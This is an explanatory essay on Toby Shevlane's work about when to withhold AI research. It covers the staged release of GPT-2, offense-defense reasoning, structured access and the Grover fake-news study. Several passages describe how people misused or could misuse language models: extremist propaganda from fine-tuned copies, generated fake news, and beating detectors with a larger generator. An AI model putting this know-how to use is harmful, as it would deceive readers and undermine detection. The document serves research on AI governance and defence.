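# Toby Shevlane on when to withhold AI research, and the dispute over the staged release of GPT-2

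## What OpenAI withheld in 2019, and how Shevlane came to study it

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear that people would misuse it. Over the next nine months the lab published four versions of the model, from smallest to largest, and watched for harm between releases, a practice it came to call staged release. AI researchers argued through 2019 over whether OpenAI had been right, and the argument widened to publication norms, the expectations researchers share about what to publish, when, and to whom. Toby Shevlane, then in the first year of a doctorate in law at Oxford, interviewed people on both sides and built much of his later work on the case.

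A language model takes a stretch of text and estimates which word is likely to come next. By repeatedly choosing a word from these estimates, it can continue an opening in the same style. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from 8 million web pages, which its researchers gathered by following links that users of the forum site Reddit had rated well. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence* (2023), quotes a sample from OpenAI's announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The prompt was two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued in the style of a news report, naming a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. Such fluency was new in early 2019, but it was inconsistent. According to the announcement, about half the samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable. The model did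 worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

Training a model produces a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that set the strength of each connection in its neural network. The largest GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or train it further to generate, for example, product reviews or propaganda. Someone who has only the training code must first repeat the training, which for a large model can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars or more. The weights were therefore the main thing to withhold.

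In February OpenAI released a technical paper, code for generating text with the model, and the weights of the smallest version. It withheld the dataset, the training code, and the weights of the three larger versions. The small model came with a standard open-source licence, to which OpenAI added a request that people use GPT-2 responsibly and say when they had used it to generate text. Shevlane thinks it is unclear whether this request was legally binding, and knows of no attempt by OpenAI to enforce it.

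This departed sharply from the field's customs. AI researchers write up their experiments as short conference papers, and their colleagues expect them to post the code too, along with the trained model where training is expensive. Reviewers favor papers that link to their code. Sharing lets other groups check that a model performs as its makers say and build on it. But once the work is out, its authors can insist only on a citation and have no say in how others use it. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, traces this openness to a deliberate choice by the field's early leaders. Compliance was never complete; Google and Facebook, for example, kept some in-house datasets private. But risks to society had played no part in these customs, and Shevlane knows of no attempt before 2019 to redesign them around those risks.

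### The four releases

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and a reader could have taken the decision for a permanent partial release. The lab first set out staged release under that name in May, in an update to the original post. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the episode, give these dates and sizes:

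| 2019 | Parameters | Count in early documents | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper, sampling code |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | First version of the report, template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

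The third column gives the older figures because they still appear in writing about the case. OpenAI later attributed them to an error in its original count.

OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter model in May because it judged that many groups could already train something as capable, so withholding it would achieve little. In August it planned to release the largest model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version it had just published, could change the plan. Neither did. By the time OpenAI released the largest model on 5 November, other groups had released larger ones. OpenAI said it had kept to the sequence anyway to give the field one complete test case to learn from.

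### Why the lab held back

OpenAI listed several possible misuses, including misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. People could already write all of these by hand, but a model that wrote them passably would let a few people produce them in bulk. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers had the means to reproduce GPT-2 and publish the result, but argued that holding back would limit how many could do so at first and give the field time to discuss what such systems meant. It also wrote that it was not sure the decision was right.

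The earliest use of the phrase "malicious use of AI" that Shevlane could find is from 2016, when the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow argued online that discussions of AI safety focused too much on machines with their own goals and not enough on people with bad goals. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a long 2018 report written mostly by Oxford and Cambridge academics, with some OpenAI staff, pointed out that other groups often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. It asked, but did not answer, whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing a finding or withhold it. Soon afterwards OpenAI adopted a Charter in which it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing", and it quoted that line when it announced GPT-2. According to Shevlane, no other prominent lab was publicly making this argument at the time.

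Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff about how the decision came about. A senior member of the lab, whom he calls by the pseudonym Cameron, recalled colleagues trying out the model in 2018 and asking people whether "deep fakes for text" were something to worry about. Most people, including Cameron, were unsure. Some advised against any release before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron generated fake news about Theresa May and Brexit while in an airport and sent colleagues samples, noting how many attempts each had taken, and alarm inside the lab grew.

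Fear of misuse was only part of the reason for withholding the model. Cameron also called withholding it "a symbolic thing", and a second employee used a similar word. They reasoned that progress would speed up, and that a field that had never practised restraint would be unready for it in five years, when it might matter a great deal. Rivalry also played some part in the timing. In January 2019 Google researchers had published a blog post on a related design and named the generation of long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. OpenAI's staff concluded that similar models were coming whatever they did, and wanted to frame the discussion before someone else released one in the ordinary way.

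These staff accounts are recollections, at least some of them from a year or more later, by people with a stake in how the episode looks. But they fit the announcement, in which OpenAI described the decision as an experiment and said it hoped it would serve as a case study. The press mostly passed over this. The Next Web's headline, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), is typical, though the phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. If the staff accounts are right, showing that GPT-2 was fairly harmless does not settle whether OpenAI should have held it back, because part of the aim was to rehearse for later models.

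### What OpenAI learned between releases

While the larger models were still private, OpenAI shared them with four outside groups. Cornell University studied how readily people believe disinformation written by a language model. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists could use GPT-2. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software can recognise GPT-2's output after someone has trained the model further on specialised text.

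Partners got access to the model either through a secure interface or under a legal agreement. Those who signed the agreement could not pass the model on or use it commercially. They had to report on their work every four weeks and submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. Solaiman and colleagues describe the negotiations as extensive and concede that such a scheme would need simpler terms to work on a large scale.

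The results were mixed. The Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's news stories on a ten-point scale. The average rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model to 6.72 for the 774-million and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small last increase as a reason to release the largest model, but it also implies that most of the persuasive power had been public since August. The Middlebury group trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and got usable propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's detector identified text from the largest model about 95 per cent of the time, but the lab had estimated in August that a detector in real use would need to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

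The November report gives some reassurance about actual misuse. OpenAI's staff had watched websites and anonymous forums where people organise disinformation and harassment, and saw only a handful of explicit plans and no large-scale misuse. They found talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no code for it, and the talk had died down by mid-May. Those who took part seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this method catches amateurs and people of middling skill. State-backed groups and serious criminals do not plan on open forums, and the lab knew that several governments had experimented with the model. For most of the period, the public also had only the smaller versions to misuse. The lack of large-scale misuse might mean that caution had worked or that spammers had little use for GPT-2, and the staff could not tell which from watching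 forums.

### Shevlane and his thesis

Shevlane came to the subject from law. By his own account, he took a law degree at Cambridge and a master's in social policy evaluation at Oxford, and worked as a judicial assistant at the Court of Appeal for England and Wales. During his doctorate he was also a part-time researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He has since left academia. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) names him as a founder of Mantic, a London start-up that uses AI to forecast world events, and GovAI lists him as its chief executive.

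His first paper on the question appeared a year after the GPT-2 announcement. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing a piece of AI research helps those who would misuse it more than those who would stop them, and warn against assuming that the answer from computer security applies to AI. Allan Dafoe was a political scientist at the same centre, and OpenAI had thanked both him and Crootof for comments on drafts of its GPT-2 post.

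By 2022 Shevlane had come to think that the debate over publication norms was too narrow. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues that, as an alternative to releasing a model or withholding it, a developer can let people use it without giving them the weights, usually through an online service. His leading example is GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users in this way from 2020.

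The thesis covers both models and the ethics reviews that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, introduced in 2020. Shevlane connects the three using Stephen Hilgartner's idea of a knowledge-control regime. Hilgartner, who studied the Human Genome Project, used the term for any set of rules or customs that determines who may have, use and share a piece of knowledge. Patents are one such regime, and so is the AI field's habit of posting everything online. Shevlane wanted to know how worries about risk become part of regimes that scientists designed for other purposes.

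His main evidence is 42 interviews, most about an hour long, which he conducted with 37 people between 2019 and 2021. He also used thousands of tweets, blog posts, talks and forum discussions. The interviewees are not a random sample. He met some at conferences and found others by emailing paper authors in bulk. Most of those he emailed never replied, and he supposes that those who did were unusually interested in risk or in publishing. Several interviewees seemed to regard him almost as a journalist and grew defensive, usually by defending the existing way of publishing. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how decisions came about and what arguments people used, but not of how many AI researchers held a given view.

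Shevlane calls the thesis mainly descriptive. He does not try to establish how large the risks of AI are or who ought to govern AI research. He discloses that on 25 April 2022 he joined DeepMind, the AI lab owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, as a full-time research scientist. He had finished a draft by then but later made additions in response to his examiners and supervisor. Four of his interviewees worked at DeepMind or elsewhere in Alphabet. This disclosure matters most for the concluding chapter, where he goes beyond description and sketches a future in which companies keep their advances as trade secrets and sell access to their models, under government regulation, while academics focus on understanding how the systems work.

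## Shevlane's case: publication can help attackers more than defenders

That proposal grew out of a narrower question that Shevlane and Dafoe asked in 2020, whether publishing AI research that could be misused makes misuse worse on balance. They tentatively concluded that it does in a significant share of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security.

Shevlane and Dafoe borrowed the term "offence-defence balance" from international relations, where it describes how easy a weapon such as the machine gun makes attack compared with defence. They apply it to pieces of knowledge.

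### What each side gains

Publication gives attackers nothing if they would have had the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it themselves or by getting it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Publication also does little for people who cannot absorb and apply the knowledge, which depends on whether they read research at all and on how much money and further expertise they would need. Attackers can sometimes use defensive research too, since a forger can learn what to avoid from a description of a detector.

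Both considerations apply to defenders too. A warning is worth most where a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one matters. Where there is a single obvious way to misuse a technology, defenders have probably thought of it already. But defenders who learn something still have to act on it, so Shevlane and Dafoe add three more considerations on their side:

- how many extra people would work on a fix after publication
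- whether an effective fix exists
- how much it would cost to spread the fix to everyone who needs it

Much of the argument depends on these additions. An attacker needs only one use that works, while a defender has to find a remedy and get other people to adopt it. The size of the possible harm also matters, but it does not change which side gains more.

### Why software is a poor guide

In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and the public later, a custom known as responsible disclosure. People on both sides of the GPT-2 dispute appealed to it. OpenAI called staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan, one of two Brown University master's students who replicated GPT-2, pointed out to Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several.

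The case for openness is good in software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, because finding a software flaw is easier than making a scientific discovery. Once the maker has had time to prepare a patch, publication does little harm and protects many people.

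Shevlane and Dafoe then look at fields where these conditions fail. Research on how to make a virus helps defenders less when nobody can make a vaccine against it, though it may be worth publishing if doctors could develop a treatment in reasonable time. With locks, a fix exists but is hard to distribute. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and each building would have had to change its locks by hand. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible, and Shevlane and Dafoe attribute the dispute to the different habits of locksmiths and computer security researchers.

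Their most lopsided case is uranium enrichment. Had scientists published their methods in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities and hardly better able to protect their own. The blueprint of a centrifuge does not help anyone build a bunker. (Shevlane and Dafoe do note that a country with a bomb of its own may deter an attack.)

They argue that AI is less like software than AI researchers had assumed, because AI systems imitate people and their misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used generated speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch and few would want to. Warning the public about machine-written text has a similar drawback, since people who heed the warning may stop believing true reports as well.

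Attackers can train their systems to evade software that detects fakes, and even an accurate detector may be impractical. To catch the fake chief executive, someone might have to monitor telephone calls, pay for a lot of computation and tolerate false alarms about ordinary conversations.

Shevlane and Dafoe also consider who would have made the discovery without the publication. On a platform such as Facebook, the defender is a company with many AI researchers, who may well find the defensive insight themselves. Smaller attackers then learn much more from the publication than the company does. Some governments could also do the research unaided, but Shevlane and Dafoe object to judging a release by its most capable attackers when many others have less talent and computing power. This argument is weaker where the defender is not a large platform. For example, an employee who answers a phone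 call from a faked voice has no research department to find the defensive insight.

Shevlane and Dafoe base this argument on examples and took no measurements. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, takes up their warning about software and calls the balance between offense and defense unsettled for such systems. The same system can speed up both kinds of work, and there is still no public benchmark that compares the two when the system runs on its own.

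### The Goldilocks zone

Publication does most for people who are skilled enough to use a result but would not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". They draw it as a curve without numbers, so the figures below are an illustration and not theirs. Suppose that

benefit = chance of applying the work × (1 − chance of finding it anyway)

| Actor | Chance of applying it | Chance of finding it anyway | Benefit |
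|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.095 |
| Competent small group | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| Novice | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The small group gains more than six times as much as the state laboratory, which had little left to learn, and more than twelve times as much as the novice, who cannot use the work. But a state might do far more harm with a small gain than a small group with a large one, and a full estimate of the danger would also need the number of actors of each kind.

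The zone depends on the kind of knowledge published. In what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Einstein case", only a handful of scientists could have made the discovery, so publication helps even strong laboratories. If the state laboratory's chance of finding the result falls to 0.1, its benefit rises to 0.855. The other extreme is the "script kiddie", security slang for someone who runs attack code that others wrote. If a ready-made tool raises the novice's chance of applying the work to 0.8, the novice's benefit is also 0.8.

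An AI release can contain several kinds of knowledge, which help different people. The ideas in the paper matter most to capable groups that had nearly reached them on their own. The code matters more to less skilled people, because a strong group can rebuild it from the paper. The weights help those who could not afford to train the model. By this reasoning, OpenAI's decision to publish the GPT-2 paper and withhold the larger models held back people who lacked money or skill but did little to hinder a well-funded laboratory.

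### "Someone else will publish it"

When Shevlane and Dafoe assess counterfactual possession, they count what attackers would discover on their own, but not what other scientists would publish. On their view, researchers cannot justify publishing by saying that another group is about to publish the same result anyway. Researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Shevlane and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to the argument that a paper adds only a little to what is already public. If every group relied on that argument, the whole field could publish something dangerous in small steps without anyone having decided to.

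They also advise researchers to judge a line of work by where it is heading. One objection in 2019 was that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda. By the end of that year, other teams had built models that could write text to fit a given headline. Even if researchers follow this advice, other groups may not show the same restraint.

Shevlane and Dafoe call their analysis preliminary and limit it to deliberate misuse. They leave out military instability and unemployment, and deal with accidents only in an appendix, where they point out that researchers can sometimes fix a faulty system before releasing it. They also leave out most of the benefits of openness, including economic growth, scientific progress and public oversight of research. The paper is therefore not a general argument for secrecy, since a publication could be bad for security and still be worthwhile.

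### From withholding to structured access

By 2022 Shevlane thought choosing what to publish and what to withhold could never work well for technology with both good and bad uses. A hospital can release some facts about a patient and keep others private, but practical know-how is not so easily separated. Shevlane says users either know too little to use the technology at all or know enough to use it as they like.

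Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers feared would say offensive things. They therefore published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find a substitute online. He finds a similar fault in the staged release of GPT-2. The smaller versions were less useful for misuse only because they were less capable at everything, and OpenAI could not control how people modified them after downloading them. He therefore does not count the release as structured access. Publishers also cannot take information back or stop recipients from passing it on.

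With structured access, the developer sets what Shevlane calls use controls, either by training the model to avoid certain tasks or by vetting the people who apply for access. The developer also needs controls on modification and reproduction, because anyone who can retrain or copy the model can remove the use controls. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 allowed customers to extract keywords from a passage, forbade spam, and left uses such as social media posts to case-by-case review. The company could watch for violations and end customers' access.

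A developer that runs its own model can also withdraw a harmful capability, at least until someone else builds an equivalent. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary for GovAI, Shevlane connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects are clear, it is too late to reverse them.

### How much access researchers need

Researchers who download a model can examine its inner workings, whereas GPT-3's users could mostly only send it text and read the reply. Shevlane accepts in the thesis that this limited their research. Outsiders worked under quotas, could not search the training data, and could not compare versions of the model from different stages of training. They also could not see its activations, which record how strongly each artificial neuron responds to an input. Connor Leahy of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, told him that "99.9%"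 of what was interesting about GPT-3 happened in this hidden processing. Another interviewee thought the restrictions mattered less in practice, because researchers still had so much to learn from small models that anyone could download.

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what model access researchers use. None of the 44 papers on alignment (getting models to behave as people intend) or interpretability (explaining how models work inside) relied on an online service alone, but five of the 15 papers that tested models' abilities or safety did. The sample leans towards AI companies and specialist safety groups, whose staff often have their own models. But the interviews also suggest that access matters, as seven researchers, all based mainly at universities,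 said it could decide whether they took on a project.

Researchers also draw wrong conclusions when they lack information. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to a training method, and learned after publication that the model's makers had not used it.

Even so, Bucknall and Trager do not recommend open release. They want companies to build a separate service for research, with stable versions, more detail about each model and the ability to train it further. Companies would give the deepest access to the researchers they trust most. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that this carries risks for the companies. Disclosing even a model's size can give rivals a target, and people can cheaply imitate a model by training another on its answers.

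Outsiders who test AI models for dangerous abilities still had limited access in early 2026, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). They often saw only inputs and outputs. They had about a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A dishonest tester with full access to a model's internals might reconstruct parts of it, but Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and using safeguards common in other industries.

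Supporters of open models doubt that an online service can give researchers enough access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that some interpretability and alignment research needs direct access to the parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes letting only researchers with verified credentials download models that are too risky to release openly. This would help people who study a model's internals, but any of them could pass on a copy, which is the problem Shevlane raised in 2022.

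The objection is strong against the services companies have offered but weaker against structured access as an idea, since a developer could run an outsider's analysis on its own machines and send back the results, as Shevlane suggested. It is still unclear how much a developer can reveal this way before someone can copy the model.

### A field organised around products

In the thesis, Shevlane is less hopeful about careful decisions of any kind. Staged release, the GPT-3 service and the ethics reviews at NeurIPS all relied on judging cases one at a time, based on what people knew about the risks. Shevlane thinks this looks more principled than it is, because the people in charge start from what they can control and then find risks to fit. NeurIPS organisers, for instance, searched accepted papers for the word "surveillance". They could ask authors to write about the subject more carefully,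 but could do nothing about the large share of AI research that indirectly helps people build surveillance systems.

None of these schemes seriously dealt with the gradual build-up of capabilities across the field, which he thinks may be the most dangerous thing about AI research. He calls them "arguably no more rational or principled than a blanket policy". Delaying all of a laboratory's papers by a year might seem arbitrary, but it could more closely match how risk arises. He adds that such a delay would not be enough by itself. This differs from his position in 2020, when he and Dafoe offered a framework that researchers could apply even to a single publication.

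Structured access has a gap here too, because it controls a model but not the published methods behind it. Shevlane considers what would happen if researchers kept publishing their methods until someone built artificial general intelligence, a machine at least as capable as people at most kinds of thinking. Every rival with enough computing power would then be "just one paper's worth of innovation away" from building one too. The first laboratory's safety plans would achieve little unless all the others adopted them.

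For this reason, the thesis ends by sketching a field built on trade secrets and regulation, more like chip design or pharmaceuticals. Companies could share new methods with each other in joint projects, and could let customers train models with methods hidden from the customers. Governments would set safety standards and decide which capabilities companies may offer. Academics would give up building stronger systems, but would get access to versions of the companies' models saved during training. Shevlane says it would be difficult to give academics what they need to judge safety without revealing how to build the system. It may not be fully possible, since someone who learns how a model acquired a skill also learns something about how to produce that skill.

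Shevlane offers this as an option to consider if the gravest fears about AI are correct. He concedes that we might not be able to trust companies with safety or trust governments to regulate them. In 2022 he had already responded to the objection that structured access concentrates power. He wrote that regulators or an independent body could take over decisions about access, and that open release spreads power less widely than people assume. It lets everyone use a technology but gives nobody a say in how others use it. He compares this to putting handcuffs on general sale, which would not give the public the power of arrest. The comparison weakens the claim that open release makes people equal, but it does not show that companies should be in control.

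Outside supervision of the kind he had in mind was still patchy in 2026. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from the middle of that year, warned of a widening gap between the models company staff could use and those available to outside safety researchers. It reported that in late June the public could not buy access to the strongest models. Commenters said that OpenAI had let the evaluation group METR test GPT-5.6 Sol without the model's usual safeguards, but that Apollo, another evaluator, had no such access to Anthropic's Fable. One commenter thought METR should keep quiet about any special access so that the companies would not be burdened with requests from others, at least while evaluators were "relying solely on their goodwill".

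## The case for open release, and Shevlane's replies

In the first days after the GPT-2 announcement, researchers were already complaining about depending on a laboratory's goodwill. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, described the early reaction in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). He wrote that the general mood was amazement and concern, but that academics who work on language mostly objected, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to hold it back except publicity.

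### Science that others can check

Hugh Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford, made the scientific case for open release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. He argued that AI had advanced so fast partly because researchers could build on one another's code instead of redoing the work, and that if a lab as admired as OpenAI stopped sharing, others might follow. He also argued that researchers need to be able to test extraordinary claims. He granted that nobody would doubt OpenAI's result, but warned that "even if you do not lie, others will".

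Zhang also doubted the evidence. OpenAI had picked its unicorn story from several attempts, and a prompt about unicorns that speak English makes nonsense harder to notice. For example, the story gives the animals four horns just after naming them for their one distinctive horn. Zhang corrected part of this criticism after Alec Radford, first author of the GPT-2 paper, told Zhang that he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. The correction said that the right ones were much closer to the showcase.

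Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, said on a panel reported in VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2019) that withholding the model would hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, who have the fewest resources, and would do little to stop malicious people from copying it. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios, for *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), that the decision "feels like a worst-of-both-worlds compromise". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed out that a few rich companies already did much of the leading research. It said that the custom of publishing put some social pressure on them to share it, and that OpenAI was weakening that custom.

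Shevlane and Dafoe's own reasoning supports Anandkumar here, because withholding the weights holds back people who could use a model but not afford to train it, and these include graduate students as well as spammers.

The most careful critic of the publicity was Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019). He thought OpenAI's worry may well have been sincere. He had worried about machine-written text since 2015, when he trained networks to fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he found GPT-2 "straight down the middle of the mainstream", the sort of advance he would expect from any of tens of labs within a month or two, and could not see what withholding it achieved. OpenAI had made matters worse by briefing selected journalists under embargo, as The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s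 big bad text generator* describes. Some reporters had tried the model before other scientists had heard of it.

Shevlane replies that staged release requires a lab to name an ability that is both dangerous and new, while most AI papers are small steps. Scientists also earn credit for new and powerful abilities, so a lab can hardly announce a risk without seeming to claim a breakthrough. Academics already resented company labs for promoting their papers too well, and many took the warning as a boast. One joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by 0.8, adding, "So it's dangerous now."

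Shevlane also found that many researchers try to manage what the public thinks of AI. They fear that excitement will turn to disappointment and that funding will disappear, as it has before. OpenAI had gone against an informal habit among researchers of playing down the pace of progress.

This explains the hostility better than it answers the charge, since a lab would have briefed the press whether it wanted attention or wanted to raise an alarm. Shevlane also grants part of Lipton's point. Because OpenAI had to show that something was new, it concentrated on text generation and neglected other risks, such as automated surveillance of what people write. Existing models that anyone could download, like Google's BERT, were already about as useful for surveillance as GPT-2.

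He concedes more on access for researchers. A group at the University of Washington applied to study GPT-2, but OpenAI offered only a demonstration version of the second- or third-largest model, with no way to change how it chose words. The group built its own model instead. OpenAI's caution towards researchers therefore encouraged some of the copying it was meant to delay. The lab would also have benefited from researchers' help. Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee, recalled a colleague warning in April 2019 that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about release.

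EFF also criticised the comparison with responsible disclosure, because fake news has no vendor to warn and no patch to wait for. It argued that the public has to prepare, and that delay leaves the public less prepared while powerful groups catch up. A year later, Shevlane and Dafoe also stressed the lack of a patch, but saw it as a reason for more caution. The two sides disagree about whether publication lets anyone build a defence.

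### Grover and the defenders' case

The Washington group tried to show that it does. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) describe Grover, a model that writes news articles on request. They treated an article as five fields (website, date, authors, headline and body) and trained the model to fill in any field from the others. Someone could supply a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", have Grover write the body, then have it generate an author and improve the headline. The three versions matched GPT-2 models in size, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The training text was 120 gigabytes of news, and the largest version took two weeks and about $25,000 to train.

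Zellers and colleagues then paid online workers to rate 100 articles of each of four kinds. Grover's ordinary news scored lower than real news, but its propaganda scored higher than human-written propaganda. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, their overall trustworthiness score rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. The workers judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is mostly a matter of style. The experiment did not test whether anyone believed the claims.

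The same model, with some further training, could also detect its own writing. The team gave each detector 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 human ones to learn from, then tested it on an even mixture of the two, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Against the largest Grover, the detectors scored as follows:

| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover, largest | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
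| Grover, middle | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT, large | 340 million | 68.0% |

Zellers and colleagues concluded that Grover itself was the best defence against Grover. The table only partly supports this, because much of the largest model's lead comes from its size. Among detectors of similar size, Grover leads by about nine points.

They also offer an explanation for that lead. A language model trains on human writing and never on its own, so if it picks words freely it drifts further from human style as it goes on. To limit the drift, programmers let it choose only among its likeliest words, for example those that together make up 96 per cent of the probability. People do not obey this limit. The chance that a human text of *n* words stays inside it throughout is

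0.96ⁿ

which for 100 words is already under 2 per cent. Machine text always stays inside. A detector built from the generator ranks words in almost the same way, so it can tell where the cut-off lies.

A platform would face harder conditions than the test. The detector did little better than guess when it had a few hundred articles or fewer from the largest Grover to learn from, though its accuracy rose to about 78 per cent when it could also learn from a smaller Grover's articles. Real news is also not an even mixture of human-written and machine-written articles. Suppose one article in 100 is machine-written and the detector is right 92 per cent of the time about both kinds. Out of 10,000 articles, it would catch 92 fakes and wrongly flag 792 real ones. At the 99.9 per cent accuracy that OpenAI thought necessary, it would catch nearly all 100 fakes and wrongly flag about ten real articles.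 OpenAI's own detector reached about 95 per cent.

In *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019), lead author Rowan Zellers defended the decision to publish. By then his team had put the smaller generators online and given the largest to more than 30 research groups that had applied. Applicants were lightly vetted. Zellers told Shevlane that he searched for their names on Google, and that having an educational address might help. The team released the largest model to everyone that September.

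In the essay Zellers argues that Grover was not yet dangerous, because people still had to steer it and long machine-written articles are easy to detect. He adds that a serious propagandist would not need his copy, since anyone with $35,000 could train one and a government could train something larger. He also argues that researchers needed the weights themselves, because an online service would either fail to stop attackers or hinder people working on defences. But his own results weaken the claim about detection, because accuracy fell below 81 per cent when the generator was larger than the detector. A propagandist with a bigger model would therefore have had a good chance of getting past the published defence.

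In an interview, Shevlane asked Zellers to imagine giving the public 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests, and to explain why that would make the world more dangerous if releasing Grover with its detector made it safer. Zellers agreed about the guns, but said researchers should still be able to study them in order to design better protection. Shevlane replies in the thesis that this assumes the gun's inner workings give a clue to the defence, which will not always be true. That is a fair warning about AI in general, but it applies less well to Grover, because Grover's weights did supply the best detector available.

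Shevlane makes a stronger point when he asks who would use the detector. Someone would have to run everything on the internet through it, websites would have to pay, and users would have to put up with it. Zellers accepted that detectors were not the "be-all and end-all" and that platforms and the public would have to want them.

Detectors have improved a great deal since. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. The best, Pangram, rarely mistook human writing for machine writing or the reverse. It was the only one that could keep false accusations to one in 200 human-written texts without missing much machine-written text. Much of the test material came from models whose makers keep the weights private. This weakens the case for open release, because it suggests that developers can build a good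 detector without the weights, using a large supply of the model's writing from an online service. Good detection is also less useful against propaganda than it would have been in 2019, because so many people now use AI for honest writing that readers can't tell much about whether a text is true from knowing that a machine wrote it.

Zhang had relied on public scepticism instead. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as bombs, from deceptive ones, which lose most of their power once people know about them. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop has done little damage because everyone has heard of it. The argument has some force, but people can learn that a machine writes convincing fakes without having a copy of it. Scepticism can also spread to true reports, as Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out.

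### Knowledge and machinery

Shevlane often found a more general belief behind these arguments, that scientists produce knowledge and that knowledge does good. He asked a senior researcher at a large company what they would do with a model they thought harmful on balance. The researcher could not think of such a case, and said that even pioneers of nuclear physics such as Einstein and Feynman felt their work had been good for the world. Shevlane points out that Einstein said it was a great mistake to sign a letter in favour of an American bomb, and that Feynman became depressed after Hiroshima.

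Shevlane's main reply is that a trained model is a working tool as well as a piece of knowledge. Its makers can use it for many things with little idea what its billions of numbers mean. Few were trying to find out, since only about ten of the 1,449 papers submitted to one leading conference in 2019 were about explaining how models work inside. He also asked several researchers how much of AI research could be even remotely useful for surveillance. One said probably all of it, and another said over half.

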